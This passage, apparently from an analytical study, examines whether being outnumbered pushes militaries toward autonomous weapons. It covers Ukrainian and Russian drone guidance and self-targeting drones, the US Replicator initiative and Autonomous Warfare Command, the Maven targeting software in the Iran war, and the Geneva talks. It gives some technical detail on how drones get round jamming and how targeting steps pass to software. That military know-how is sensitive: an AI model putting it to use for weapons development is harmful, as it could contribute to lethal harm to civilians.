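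Much of this case rests on interviews with participants, who had reason to think well of their work. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show a direct link between Work's efforts and the 2018 strategy. Russia's seizure of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea would have pushed the Pentagon in the same direction without him. Even if the defenders are right, they credit Work with a new view of China and Russia, not with handing targeting decisions to machines.

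Work left office in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired only one meeting of the panel that had run the Third Offset, and the panel last met in mid-2018. At the meeting Shanahan chaired, its members briefed him on Maven and on why AI deserved his attention. Kathryn Harris, who had worked on the Third Offset from the start, believes the conversations that followed led to the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

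## Ukraine and Russia, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine's war against Russia is the most direct test so far of whether being outnumbered leads an army to hand targeting to machines. Since the full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine has been looking for a technical edge while fighting. By late 2026 both armies had drones that could finish an attack on their own against a target a pilot had marked. Both were also testing drones that chose their own targets, and Russia, the larger side, had probably gone further. Jamming explains both armies' move toward autonomous drones better than the balance of troops does.

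### How far Ukraine is outnumbered

Russia had about three and a half times Ukraine's population before the invasion, but the forces in the field were closer in size. President Zelensky said in January 2025 that Ukraine had 880,000 troops and that about 600,000 Russians were fighting them. The Ukrainians had to guard the whole country, however, while the Russians could concentrate their forces in a few places and outnumber them there.

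Ukrainian officers believe they are outnumbered. Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. The study gives no force ratio, but cites Russia's "substantial numerical superiority" as the reason Ukraine wants machines to replace soldiers in direct combat.

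Neither government publishes its stocks of shells, and drones have taken over much of the artillery's work. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until July 2026, says drones carry out 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). He was promoting a new military robotics venture when he gave the figure, so it may be too high.

Ukraine may not be outnumbered in drones. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Ukraine built about 2 million in 2024 and set aside around €30 billion to buy 9 million in 2026. Spread evenly over the year and a 1,100-kilometre front, the 9 million would come to about 22 drones per kilometre per day. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026) describes a Russian drone grouping that received 560 a day for roughly 30 kilometres of front, or about 18 per kilometre.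 The comparison is rough, because Ukraine's total includes long-range drones and the Russian grouping may have received more than its share.

### Flying an attack drone by hand

The most common attack drone is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter carrying explosives. A camera on its nose sends live video by radio to a pilot, who sends back manual commands for tilt, turn and power all the way to the target. CSIS's interviewees reported signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time a lorry at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 to 42 metres, so the pilot has to guess where it will be.

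A jammer broadcasts powerful noise on the drone's frequencies, so its receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's weaker signal. Russian troops put small jammers on or near valuable equipment, each protecting a circle of 200 to 300 metres. A drone flying at 20 metres a second takes about 12 seconds to cross 250 metres, during which the pilot may be unable to steer it. Other jammers cover much larger areas. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones.

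A drone can avoid jamming without AI if a fibre-optic cable connects it to its pilot. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) found that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and chose to build more fibre-optic drones instead. In the Russian grouping, 111 of the 560 daily drones were fibre-optic. Russia has also improved the satellite navigation of its guided bombs. Researchers cited in Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) credit this change with making the bombs much more accurate despite Ukrainian jamming.

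### Letting the drone finish the attack

Terminal guidance lets a drone complete the last part of its flight without a pilot. CSIS describes how this works with VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian systems:

1. The pilot enters a code before the mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting software.
2. The pilot flies towards the target area while the screen shows how strong the radio signal is.
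3. If jamming disrupts the link on the way, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
4. The pilot finds a target in an enlarged part of the picture and locks on to it.
5. The onboard computer flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections, for instance towards thinner armour.

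Only the last of the five targeting steps passes to the machine, so the drone would count as semi-autonomous under the American directive.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs $50 to $100. One algorithm follows the target in the video while another flies the drone. The distance at which such systems can recognize and lock on to a target in combat has grown from 300 metres to about a kilometre. A drone 300 metres from its target might already be at the edge of a jammer's range, but at a kilometre the pilot can usually mark the target before a small jammer has any effect.

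A drone with this guidance will probably hit a tank, but not necessarily the part where a small charge does the most damage. Early Russian versions sometimes failed altogether. In footage from January 2024, a Lancet attack drone locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved away at the last moment.

Some software also takes over part of the search. A module called ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, automatically identifies infantry, cars, lorries, artillery and tanks in the drone's video. This helps a tired pilot who might miss a camouflaged gun. It also brings the drone closer to selecting its own targets, because once software can find and classify a tank, the only remaining step is for people to authorise it to attack.

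### Hit rates, pilots and cost

The best available estimates of hit rates come from CSIS's interviews. The other columns are calculated from these rates, assuming each flight takes ten minutes of a pilot's time.

| How the drone flies | Flights that hit | Drones per hit | Pilot's time per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, typical pilot | 10–15% | 7 to 10 | 67 to 100 minutes |
| By hand, highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 2 to 3 | 20 to 33 minutes |
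| With terminal guidance | 70–80% | 1 to 2 | About 13 minutes |

On these figures, guidance cuts the pilot's time per hit by at least four-fifths compared with a typical pilot flying by hand. The saving comes entirely from fewer misses, because each drone still needs its own pilot until it locks on. The Russian grouping had 293 people assigned to its deeper zone and 165 nearer the front. That is between one and two drones per person per day, depending on whether the 560 drones were for both zones, and some of those people were probably not pilots.

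Neither army is known to have fielded a swarm of drones that make decisions together under one person's direction. Ukraine had run only small experiments by early 2025. The Russian company Kronshtadt had promoted swarms since 2021, but *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) found no evidence that the company had delivered one.

Guidance also saves money and shortens training. Even if the module doubled the price of a drone, two guided drones would cost about half as much as the eight or nine unguided drones otherwise needed per target. Soldiers can learn the automatic functions in half an hour to a day, while flying an FPV drone well by hand takes many hours of practice.

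There is some reason to doubt the figure of 70 to 80 percent. People from several military units and companies agreed on it, but some of them sell the modules, and it does not come from a controlled trial. It may leave out drones that crashed before locking on, and the best units may have received the modules first. It is also a little surprising that both armies put so much effort into fibre-optic cable if guided drones were hitting four times out of five in 2024.

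In 2024 Ukraine ordered 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent of the total. Bondar estimated that the military's goal for 2025 was to have it on at least half the drones it bought, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If the military met that goal, and the guided drones hit 75 percent of the time and the rest 12 or 13 percent, the same number of drones would hit more than three times as many targets.

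### Drones that choose their own targets

In the next step, the pilot no longer marks the target. Before launch, someone gives the drone a route and an area to search. No one makes any decisions after take-off, and there is no control link to jam. The drone navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain. Near its destination, the software looks for the kinds of object it has learned to recognize, picks one and attacks.

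Russia's V2U is the clearest example. According to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*, it appeared at the front in spring 2025, has a wingspan of about 1.2 metres and flies for up to an hour with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for an operator to control them, but found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The caution is sensible, because a drone without an operator could just be flying to a fixed point rather than choosing among targets. Bondar also cites the drones' behaviour in battle, including selecting targets and flying in groups whose members apparently recognized one another by painted markings.

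The best-documented attack took place in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence from a New York Times investigation. The drone was one of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found cameras and Nvidia Jetson Orin computers in the wreckage of such drones, but no antennas for an operator's signals. The unencrypted memory held images of the terrain and code for the types of object to attack. The newspaper published photographs from two other drones, but not of the one that killed the three people.

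According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), an operator had sent the drone to that petrol station, and its developers had trained it to look for propane tanks. It failed to get around a nearby building and exploded there. A person had therefore chosen a civilian site and left the drone to choose where on it to strike, a narrower choice than searching a valley for battle tanks. The deaths resulted at least partly from the drone flying badly rather than from it mistaking one object for another.

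Bondar called this the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian autonomous drone, but Bondar's April report says Russia kept developing the V2U despite civilian casualties. Those earlier casualties may have been injuries, or deaths with weaker evidence.

Russia has continued its experiments. On 2 December drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December. The brief cites Ivan Luzghin, a Ukrainian analyst who counted 60 to 65 jet-powered drones over the city in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia was using the capital as a test range, since cameras work better by day and residents' videos show what the drones hit.

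Ukraine may have tried the idea earlier. The developer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi told *New Scientist* in 2026 that drones without an operator may have killed soldiers in a trial about two years before (recounted in Шподарева, 2026, *Без оператора і без зв’язку*, "Without an operator and without a link"). This is one developer's recollection. Bondar said in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine (GZERO Media, *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*), but the two accounts need not conflict, because a single trial is not a deployment.

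By summer 2026 the Ukrainian military was testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to Fedorov. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* ("Development can no longer be stopped", 2026) reports that Ukraine's Khartiia brigade also uses the Bumblebee, an American-designed drone that can pick out a target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot. But until that summer, Meduza notes, the Ukrainian and Russian armies had used machine vision on a large scale only after an operator had picked the target.

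### Why Ukraine kept people in charge

Human approval of attacks in Ukraine rested more on practice than on law. When CSIS published its study, the country had no legal or official definition of an autonomous weapon and no equivalent of the American directive. Officers nonetheless said they wanted the same arrangement, in which machines would take over every task they could do well, but people would still decide whether to attack and could override the machine.

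Some of their reasons were practical. Bad weather disrupts sensors, and both armies use inflatable tanks and other decoys. Recognition software also makes mistakes that its developers cannot always explain or predict. Officials said they intended to follow international law, which is unsettled on these weapons.

Both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so self-targeting drones near the front might also attack their own side, as Assault Breaker's submunitions could have done. Russia tested its drones on Zaporizhzhia and Ukraine tested its drones in Crimea, both far from the attacker's own troops. That distance reduces the risk to those troops but not to civilians.

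Ukraine has used machines in place of soldiers while still relying on human judgment. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, it attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. This was a direct way to address a shortage of soldiers, but people operated every machine by remote control. Ukraine's Lyutyi drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, follows much of its route automatically, but its operators mostly fly the final approach by hand. They receive a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission.

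Automation has gone further in air defence, where Ukraine is expanding its use of interceptor drones against Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reports that the system automates 95 percent of the interception. The operator only has to choose the target, according to KP.UA's *Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "шахеди"* ("Ukrainian drones have begun shooting down Shaheds by themselves"). Propeller-driven Shaheds are slow enough to leave time for that choice. Jet-powered versions and larger raids leave less, so air defence may be one of the first areas where Ukraine lets machines choose the targets too.

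In September 2026 former defense minister Fedorov announced an "Army of Robots" project to replace people on the battlefield, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*. No deaths had been reported from the Crimean tests by late August, but there is no public record of what those drones attacked or ignored, so the lack of reported deaths is weak evidence of how reliable they are.

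### Skill, jamming and numbers

CSIS's hit rates allow a rough estimate of how much of terminal guidance's benefit comes from making up for unskilled pilots. At the middle of each range, a typical pilot hits 12.5 percent of the time, a highly skilled pilot 40 percent, and a guided drone 75 percent. Skill alone would therefore account for 27.5 of the 62.5 percentage points between the typical pilot and the guided drone, or a little under half. The other 35 points would come from problems that affect even good pilots, such as jamming, blocked signals, delay and moving targets. Skill's true share may be smaller, since good pilots are probably also better at avoiding jammers.

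The estimate has no separate share for being outnumbered, because having fewer soldiers does not directly make a drone miss. Each miss matters more to a smaller army, though, and pilots are harder to find, so part of the shortage of skill may be a shortage of people. Larger armies can also be short of pilots. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, and private schools have opened to train operators faster than the state does.

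Jamming explains the further step from terminal guidance to machine selection better than a shortage of soldiers does. Both armies were content to leave pilots in control of fibre-optic drones, whose link is almost immune to jamming. If a shortage of soldiers were the main pressure, Ukraine should have been just as eager to replace the pilots of those drones.

A radio link can also fail without enemy action. In November 2026 new speed restrictions on Starshield, SpaceX's military satellite service, reportedly caused every Ukrainian mission that depended on it to fail after three days. A country that relies on a foreign company's network has good reason to want drones that can operate without it, however many soldiers it has.

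### The larger army automated too

Russia adopted the same technology for similar reasons. Bondar attributes its move towards autonomy to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and very heavy losses. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* dates the first Russian drones with target recognition and terminal guidance to 2022–2024, before Ukraine bought such drones in large numbers.

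| Period | Ukraine | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2024 | Orders its first 10,000 drones with AI guidance; possible trial of self-selecting drones | Terminal guidance comes into wide use; Lancets have trouble locking on |
| 2025 | Wants AI guidance on half of its new drones | First Shahed with a camera and AI module; V2U at the front |
| 2026 | Expands automated interceptors; tests self-selecting drones in Crimea | Tests self-selecting Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia; sends drones with autonomous guidance against Kyiv |

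Neither side has kept a lead for long. Ukrainian manufacturers told CSIS that Russia can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, so they encrypt the software. But almost anyone can buy the parts. The Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and is also used in the German-made Vector reconnaissance drones that Ukraine flies. Sanctions have not kept American parts out of Russian drones. Among 705 AI-related components that investigators recovered from them, American companies had made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory.

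Russia also uses a software system called Glaz/Groza, which turns drone footage into target data for artillery and cuts the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. Soviet theorists had wanted much the same from the reconnaissance-fire complex.

Robert Work had predicted that authoritarian states would delegate more to machines because they distrust their junior officers. Russia may have delegated more, but the Molniya does not fit his explanation. Volunteers and civilian engineers developed it in workshops, and the state paid for mass production only after it had worked in battle. Russia's greater willingness to accept civilian deaths is at least as likely a reason.

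If the larger side automates about as fast as the smaller one, being outnumbered cannot be necessary for machine targeting. It could still have helped start the race to automate earlier in the war. A shortage of soldiers helped push Ukraine towards cheap, remotely piloted drones, their success gave Russia a reason to jam them, and the jamming gave Ukraine a reason to let the drones finish attacks on their own. But Ukraine's smaller numbers do not explain why Russia, with more people and many of the same chips, pursued automation just as hard.

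## The American turn to cheap autonomous weapons, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 American planners returned to the problem behind the first two offsets, a rival with larger forces, and proposed to answer it with thousands of cheap machines. Officials tied the plan to the size of China's forces more directly than Robert Work had tied the Third Offset. In public they promised machines that could travel and gather information by themselves, but said little about machines that would choose targets. The United States made its heaviest known use of AI in targeting in 2026, against Iran, a much weaker enemy.

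### Hicks's answer to Chinese mass

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator initiative on 28 August 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, meaning ones cheap enough to lose in large numbers, within 18 to 24 months. According to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, Hicks described China's biggest advantage as mass: "More ships. More missiles. More people." She said the United States would counter it with "mass of our own".

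In a second speech nine days later, Hicks said that such systems could help "a determined defender stop a larger aggressor" (Department of Defense, *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative*, 2023). The Japan Times (2023) identified the likely defender as Taiwan, which China might try to invade. Representative Mike Gallagher used the same reasoning that October, when he opened a House Armed Services Committee hearing by calling sheer mass China's "greatest asymmetric advantage".

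No senior official had come so close to arguing that being outnumbered leads a military to autonomous machines. But *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 account of the initiative by Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, describes a less direct path, in which the idea began in June 2023 as a way to reform how the Pentagon buys weapons. An adviser suggested concentrating on one urgently needed capability to show the rest of the department that it could move faster. The team called this "The Thing" and considered several other capabilities before settling on drones.

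Hicks chose uncrewed systems partly because the military services had neglected them. She had watched the U.S. Navy turn a planned carrier-based strike drone into a tanker for refueling crewed aircraft. The services had resisted parts of Assault Breaker in a similar way. Competition with China made the reform urgent, and Indo-Pacific Command, which would fight a war over Taiwan, had already asked for such systems. The Pentagon therefore wanted cheap drones partly because of the size of China's forces and partly because of a long-running dispute over procurement.

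It is also debatable whether Replicator was an offset, because Hicks proposed to counter a rival's large numbers of weapons with large numbers of American ones. Scharre had raised the same doubt in 2015. The American weapons would be different in kind, however, because the United States would use cheap drones against expensive ships.

The plan also does badly on Hasik's test that an offset should be hard for the rival to copy. Hicks and Sherman acknowledge that the Chinese company DJI had "all but cornered" the commercial market for small drones and made many of the drones' parts. American manufacturers had to work around a Chinese supply chain to build the weapons meant to offset China.

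### What Replicator delivered

Under Replicator, Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff picked systems that the services were already developing and tried to get them built faster. They approved the first group in December 2023, and deliveries began the following May. Replicator cost about $1 billion over two years.

Officials kept most of Replicator's list of systems secret. The systems they named in 2024 included the Switchblade 600, a small attack drone whose operator picks the target on a video screen, and Anduril's Altius, whose operator approves each attack, according to the company. These examples suggest that at least part of Replicator left target selection to people, though the classified systems may differ.

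Some doubted the target from the start. Bryan Clark, a naval analyst, told Congress in October 2023 that there was little evidence the Pentagon and its suppliers could field thousands of useful systems in time (House Armed Services Committee, *Outside Perspectives on DoD's Replicator Program*, 2023).

Clark seems to have been right. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in September 2025 that, according to current and former officials, hundreds of systems had been delivered. The exact number is classified, but The Washington Times (2025) also put it in the hundreds at the deadline. Hicks and Sherman say only that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they do not know whether it met its goal. They cite a former official who recalled that by June 2025 companies had delivered hundreds of systems and had contracts for thousands more. That would make the initiative late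 rather than a complete failure, though the thousands under contract had yet to be delivered.

Congress caused part of the delay by passing the 2024 defence budget six months late and keeping 2025 spending largely frozen at the previous year's levels. Responsible Statecraft, drawing on reporting by the Wall Street Journal, also describes systems that were unreliable, too expensive to buy in quantity, or only a concept when officials selected them. The Pentagon also had trouble finding software that could command large numbers of different drones and attack with them. Without such software, thousands of drones would have needed nearly as many operators.

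Even at full scale, the systems would not have been very cheap. If $1 billion had bought 3,000 of them, each would have cost about $330,000 on average, including software and testing. Ukraine's plan to buy 9 million drones for around €30 billion works out at roughly €3,300 each. Much of the difference comes from the range required, since a Ukrainian pilot may be ten kilometres from the target, while a drone for the western Pacific must often cross a hundred kilometres or more of sea.

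### Drones in the Taiwan Strait

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of Indo-Pacific Command, gave the best-known description of how the United States might use such drones. In June 2024 he told the Washington Post that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Drones in the air, on the water and under it would make the crossing miserable for an invasion fleet for about a month, giving other American forces time to prepare and arrive. The details are secret, including how autonomous the weapons would be.

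How much the drones would need to decide depends on when they lose contact with their operators. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would take 40 minutes to reach a ship 100 kilometres away. If China jams the link on the way, a ship moving at 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour, could have gone in any direction since the drone last received its position.

| Distance left when the link fails | Time left | How far the ship can move | Area it could be in | What the drone must do |
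|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 24 seconds | 190 metres | Already in view | Follow a ship that an operator has marked |
| 10 km | 4 minutes | 1.9 km | 11 square km | Find that ship again, or take one near it |
| 100 km | 40 minutes | 18.5 km | 1,100 square km | Search the sea and select a ship |

In the first case the drone needs only the terminal guidance that both armies already use in Ukraine, but in the last it has to do most of the targeting. The fibre-optic cables that protect many drones in Ukraine from jamming are too short for most of this distance, so the drone needs either a radio or satellite link that withstands jamming or the ability to search for targets itself. The Pentagon was paying for work on the link, at least. Replicator's second group of systems, which it announced in November 2024, included software to keep communications working under attack and to coordinate different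 kinds of drone.

Operators' attention also limits this kind of attack, mainly when the drones arrive together. If 1,000 drones reached the fleet evenly over 40 minutes and an operator needed two minutes to mark each target, 50 operators would be enough. But to saturate the fleet's defences, a commander would want all 1,000 to arrive within about two minutes. That would take 1,000 operators, or drones that can choose their own targets among the ships.

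Under the American directive, 100 drones sent against a particular convoy could count as semi-autonomous, but drones sent to sink any landing ship in the strait would not. Identifying targets could be difficult, because the Chinese army has practised carrying troops on civilian ferries, and correctly recognizing a ferry would not reveal who was on board.

### Travelling alone and choosing alone

American officials have used "autonomous" mostly for machines that move without a pilot. In her September 2023 speech, Hicks's examples were ships that steer themselves and uncrewed aircraft. She imagined solar-powered pods at sea "packed with sensors", ground robots that would carry supplies or scout ahead of troops, and too many satellites to destroy. She also described flocks of aircraft carrying out "a range of missions", which could include attacks. The Department of Defense account of the speech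 does not mention machines choosing targets.

*U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September 2026 as a response to advances in drones and "AI-enabled targeting". That phrase could describe either software that ranks targets for a person, or a drone that attacks by itself. Hegseth spent most of the announcement on procurement, training and how quickly troops could adapt their equipment. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

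Officials might have avoided discussing whether the machines would select their own targets because they had not decided, or because they did not want China to know. Hicks and Sherman write that they deliberately withheld details of Replicator from Chinese intelligence. The public record therefore shows a large American investment in uncrewed machines, but offers only weak evidence of how many will select their own targets.

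### From Replicator to a new command

Replicator continued under a different name after the administration that started it left office. In 2025 the Trump administration moved its drone work to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new office under Special Operations Command. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) describes Replicator as "limping along" by then because it lacked steady funding and a permanent home. Paparo was more positive, answering "It's alive," a quotation from the film *Young Frankenstein*, when asked in December 2025 what had become of the initiative.

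DAWG began with a budget of $225.9 million in fiscal year 2026. For the next year the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, which DefenseScoop (2026) calculated as an increase of more than 24,000 percent. The request was more than 100 times what Replicator had spent in a year. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that it was part of $75 billion sought for drones and defences against them, out of a total military request of $1.5 trillion.

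The increase is smaller than it looks. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including training, maintenance and operations. Some of this spending would previously have appeared elsewhere in the budget, so the two years are not directly comparable. None of these totals separates weapons that select targets from drones that carry supplies or monitor a coastline.

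Much of the money also depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. In October 2026 Hegseth was seeking $50 billion this way to mass-produce drones (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). As early as June, senators who write the defence budget had doubted that Congress would pass another such bill (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon said that month that if the bill failed, it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on drones (Smith, 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones*). This was a stronger commitment than Work had made in 2015, when he avoided asking the services for such cuts.

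The Pentagon's organization changed as fast as its budget. In spring 2026 Hegseth planned a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare within an existing command, according to a budget guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. At the start of July he ordered the appointment of a single manager for uncrewed systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams (2026), *Under new management*). On 30 September, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, with a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" (Peniston (2026), *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). That presumably means it would have some of the Army's or Navy's power to buy equipment and train people. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries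 discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

Hegseth assigned a team called Project Agincourt to prepare the command. It was named after the battle of 1415 in which, he said, an outnumbered English army beat a larger French one with a new technology, the longbow. The name shows that the Pentagon still thinks of drones as a weapon for the smaller side. The comparison is loose, since English archers had already used the longbow to win at Crécy in 1346, and France won the war. Archers also chose their own targets, a decision that autonomous weapons leave to software.

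The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set out a timetable in a 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). The services were to receive instructions on creating careers in robotics by 4 December. The team is to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon is to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Its mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying enemy assets that cost more than the weapons used against them.

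A new combatant command of this kind needs a law. Hegseth has some support from the Senate Armed Services Committee, which had already put a four-star command for robot warfare in its version of the annual defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). But that version is not law, and *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon. The command's start-up money was also supposed to come from the doubtful reconciliation bill, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

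West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". He could probably set up a headquarters and move people into it, but he could not give it powers or money that only Congress can grant.

### Directive 3000.09 since 2023

The rules for weapons that choose their own targets changed much less than the budget. The Pentagon replaced its 2012 directive on 25 January 2023, seven months before Replicator. The new version kept the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the review by senior officials. It added a working group to help developers prepare for that review, and required weapons that use AI to meet the department's ethical principles for AI.

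The 2023 version made one change that matters for a force made up of drones. Supervised defensive weapons had been exempt from senior review only if they protected crewed bases and vehicles. The new version also exempted those that defend drones and uncrewed ships, as long as they target only objects, not people. An uncrewed boat could therefore carry a supervised automatic gun to shoot down incoming missiles without senior review, but a drone that searched the Taiwan Strait for landing ships would still need it.

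The Pentagon does not normally disclose which weapons have gone through the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review is a real obstacle. As of early December, the White House's 90-day review was not known to have produced a replacement for the directive. Just Security's lawyers argued against rewriting the definitions, although their example of the scattered tanks suggests that the definitions leave much open to interpretation.

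The Pentagon did not want a supplier to limit its choices. In February 2026 it pressed Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, to let the military use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the best current AI was not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, but accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary for defence.

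The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that operate without human involvement, but that a company could not dictate how the military used a product. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain. If both sides meant what they said, they disagreed more about who should decide than about any planned weapon. But by seeking to remove the restriction, the Pentagon was at least keeping open the option of such weapons.

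Google's employees had objected in 2018 to software that only sorted images. Anthropic objected to a narrower use and was already supplying the military with a model for other purposes. The Pentagon's dependence on commercial AI, which Work had seen as a source of strength, had again given a company some influence over targeting.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The American military used Maven, which had started in 2017 as software for sorting drone video and had since become a much broader system from Palantir. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

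Maven is a decision-support system, so a person is supposed to approve each target. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person needs 20 minutes to check a target properly, about 14 people must be on duty at all times, which the United States can easily provide. With only five on duty, each target would get about seven minutes. There is no public figure for how many people approved the strikes or how long they took, and they may have checked some of the targets before the war began.

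The United States automated targeting against Iran, a much weaker opponent, because it had plenty of weapons and sensor data and wanted to strike before Iran could move or hide what it had. The same was true in Maven's first war, against the Islamic State. Neither case fits the argument that being outnumbered leads to machine targeting. A defender of the argument could answer that the Pentagon had developed these tools with China in mind and then used them on the enemy it happened to be fighting. That is plausible, but it would mean that fear of a strong rival affects which tools a military buys more than when it uses them.

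One of the strikes killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Press accounts citing American officials, summarized by Newsweek, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and overreliance on AI. Palantir denies that there is evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). The system reportedly used Claude at the time. In June Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*).

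Each explanation places the mistake at a different step of the attack. Outdated intelligence would be a failure of identification, and an officer working from a paper file could have killed the same children. Ignoring a warning would be a human failure of authorization. Relying too much on AI would mean that people approved the software's proposals without properly checking them, as Patriot crews had done in 2003. All three could be true at once, since a reviewer who trusts the software is less likely to notice that its information is old.

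Telling them apart would require knowing whether Maven proposed the school or a person entered it, when someone had last checked what the building was, and how long the final approval took. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Until it does, neither the strike itself nor the presence of a person at the end of the process is good evidence of whether AI caused the deaths.

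### The agreement in Geneva

Five days before that date, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva had agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text. The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding.

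The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Their positions are similar even though the United States was planning to fight a larger rival in the Pacific, while Russia was the larger side in Ukraine. Both have invested heavily in drones and would lose weapons under a strict treaty, which probably explains their resistance better than the size of their enemies does.

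Even a binding treaty might not cover the kind of delegation seen in Iran. If the drafters leave out decision-support software, as the American directive does, the treaty could restrict the drone that searches for a ship but not systems like Maven. The drafters are due to finish in late 2028, about a year after the Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to start work.

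## How China has responded, 2015 to 2026

China has more ships, missiles and people than the United States, according to Kathleen Hicks, but it is also automating its forces. American strategy probably made Chinese officers move sooner, but they already had their own research and reasons for automating. Most of the systems China is known to have bought or displayed either help people find targets or move without a pilot. There is little public evidence on whether its newest weapons choose what to attack.

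### From the Gulf War to "intelligentized" warfare

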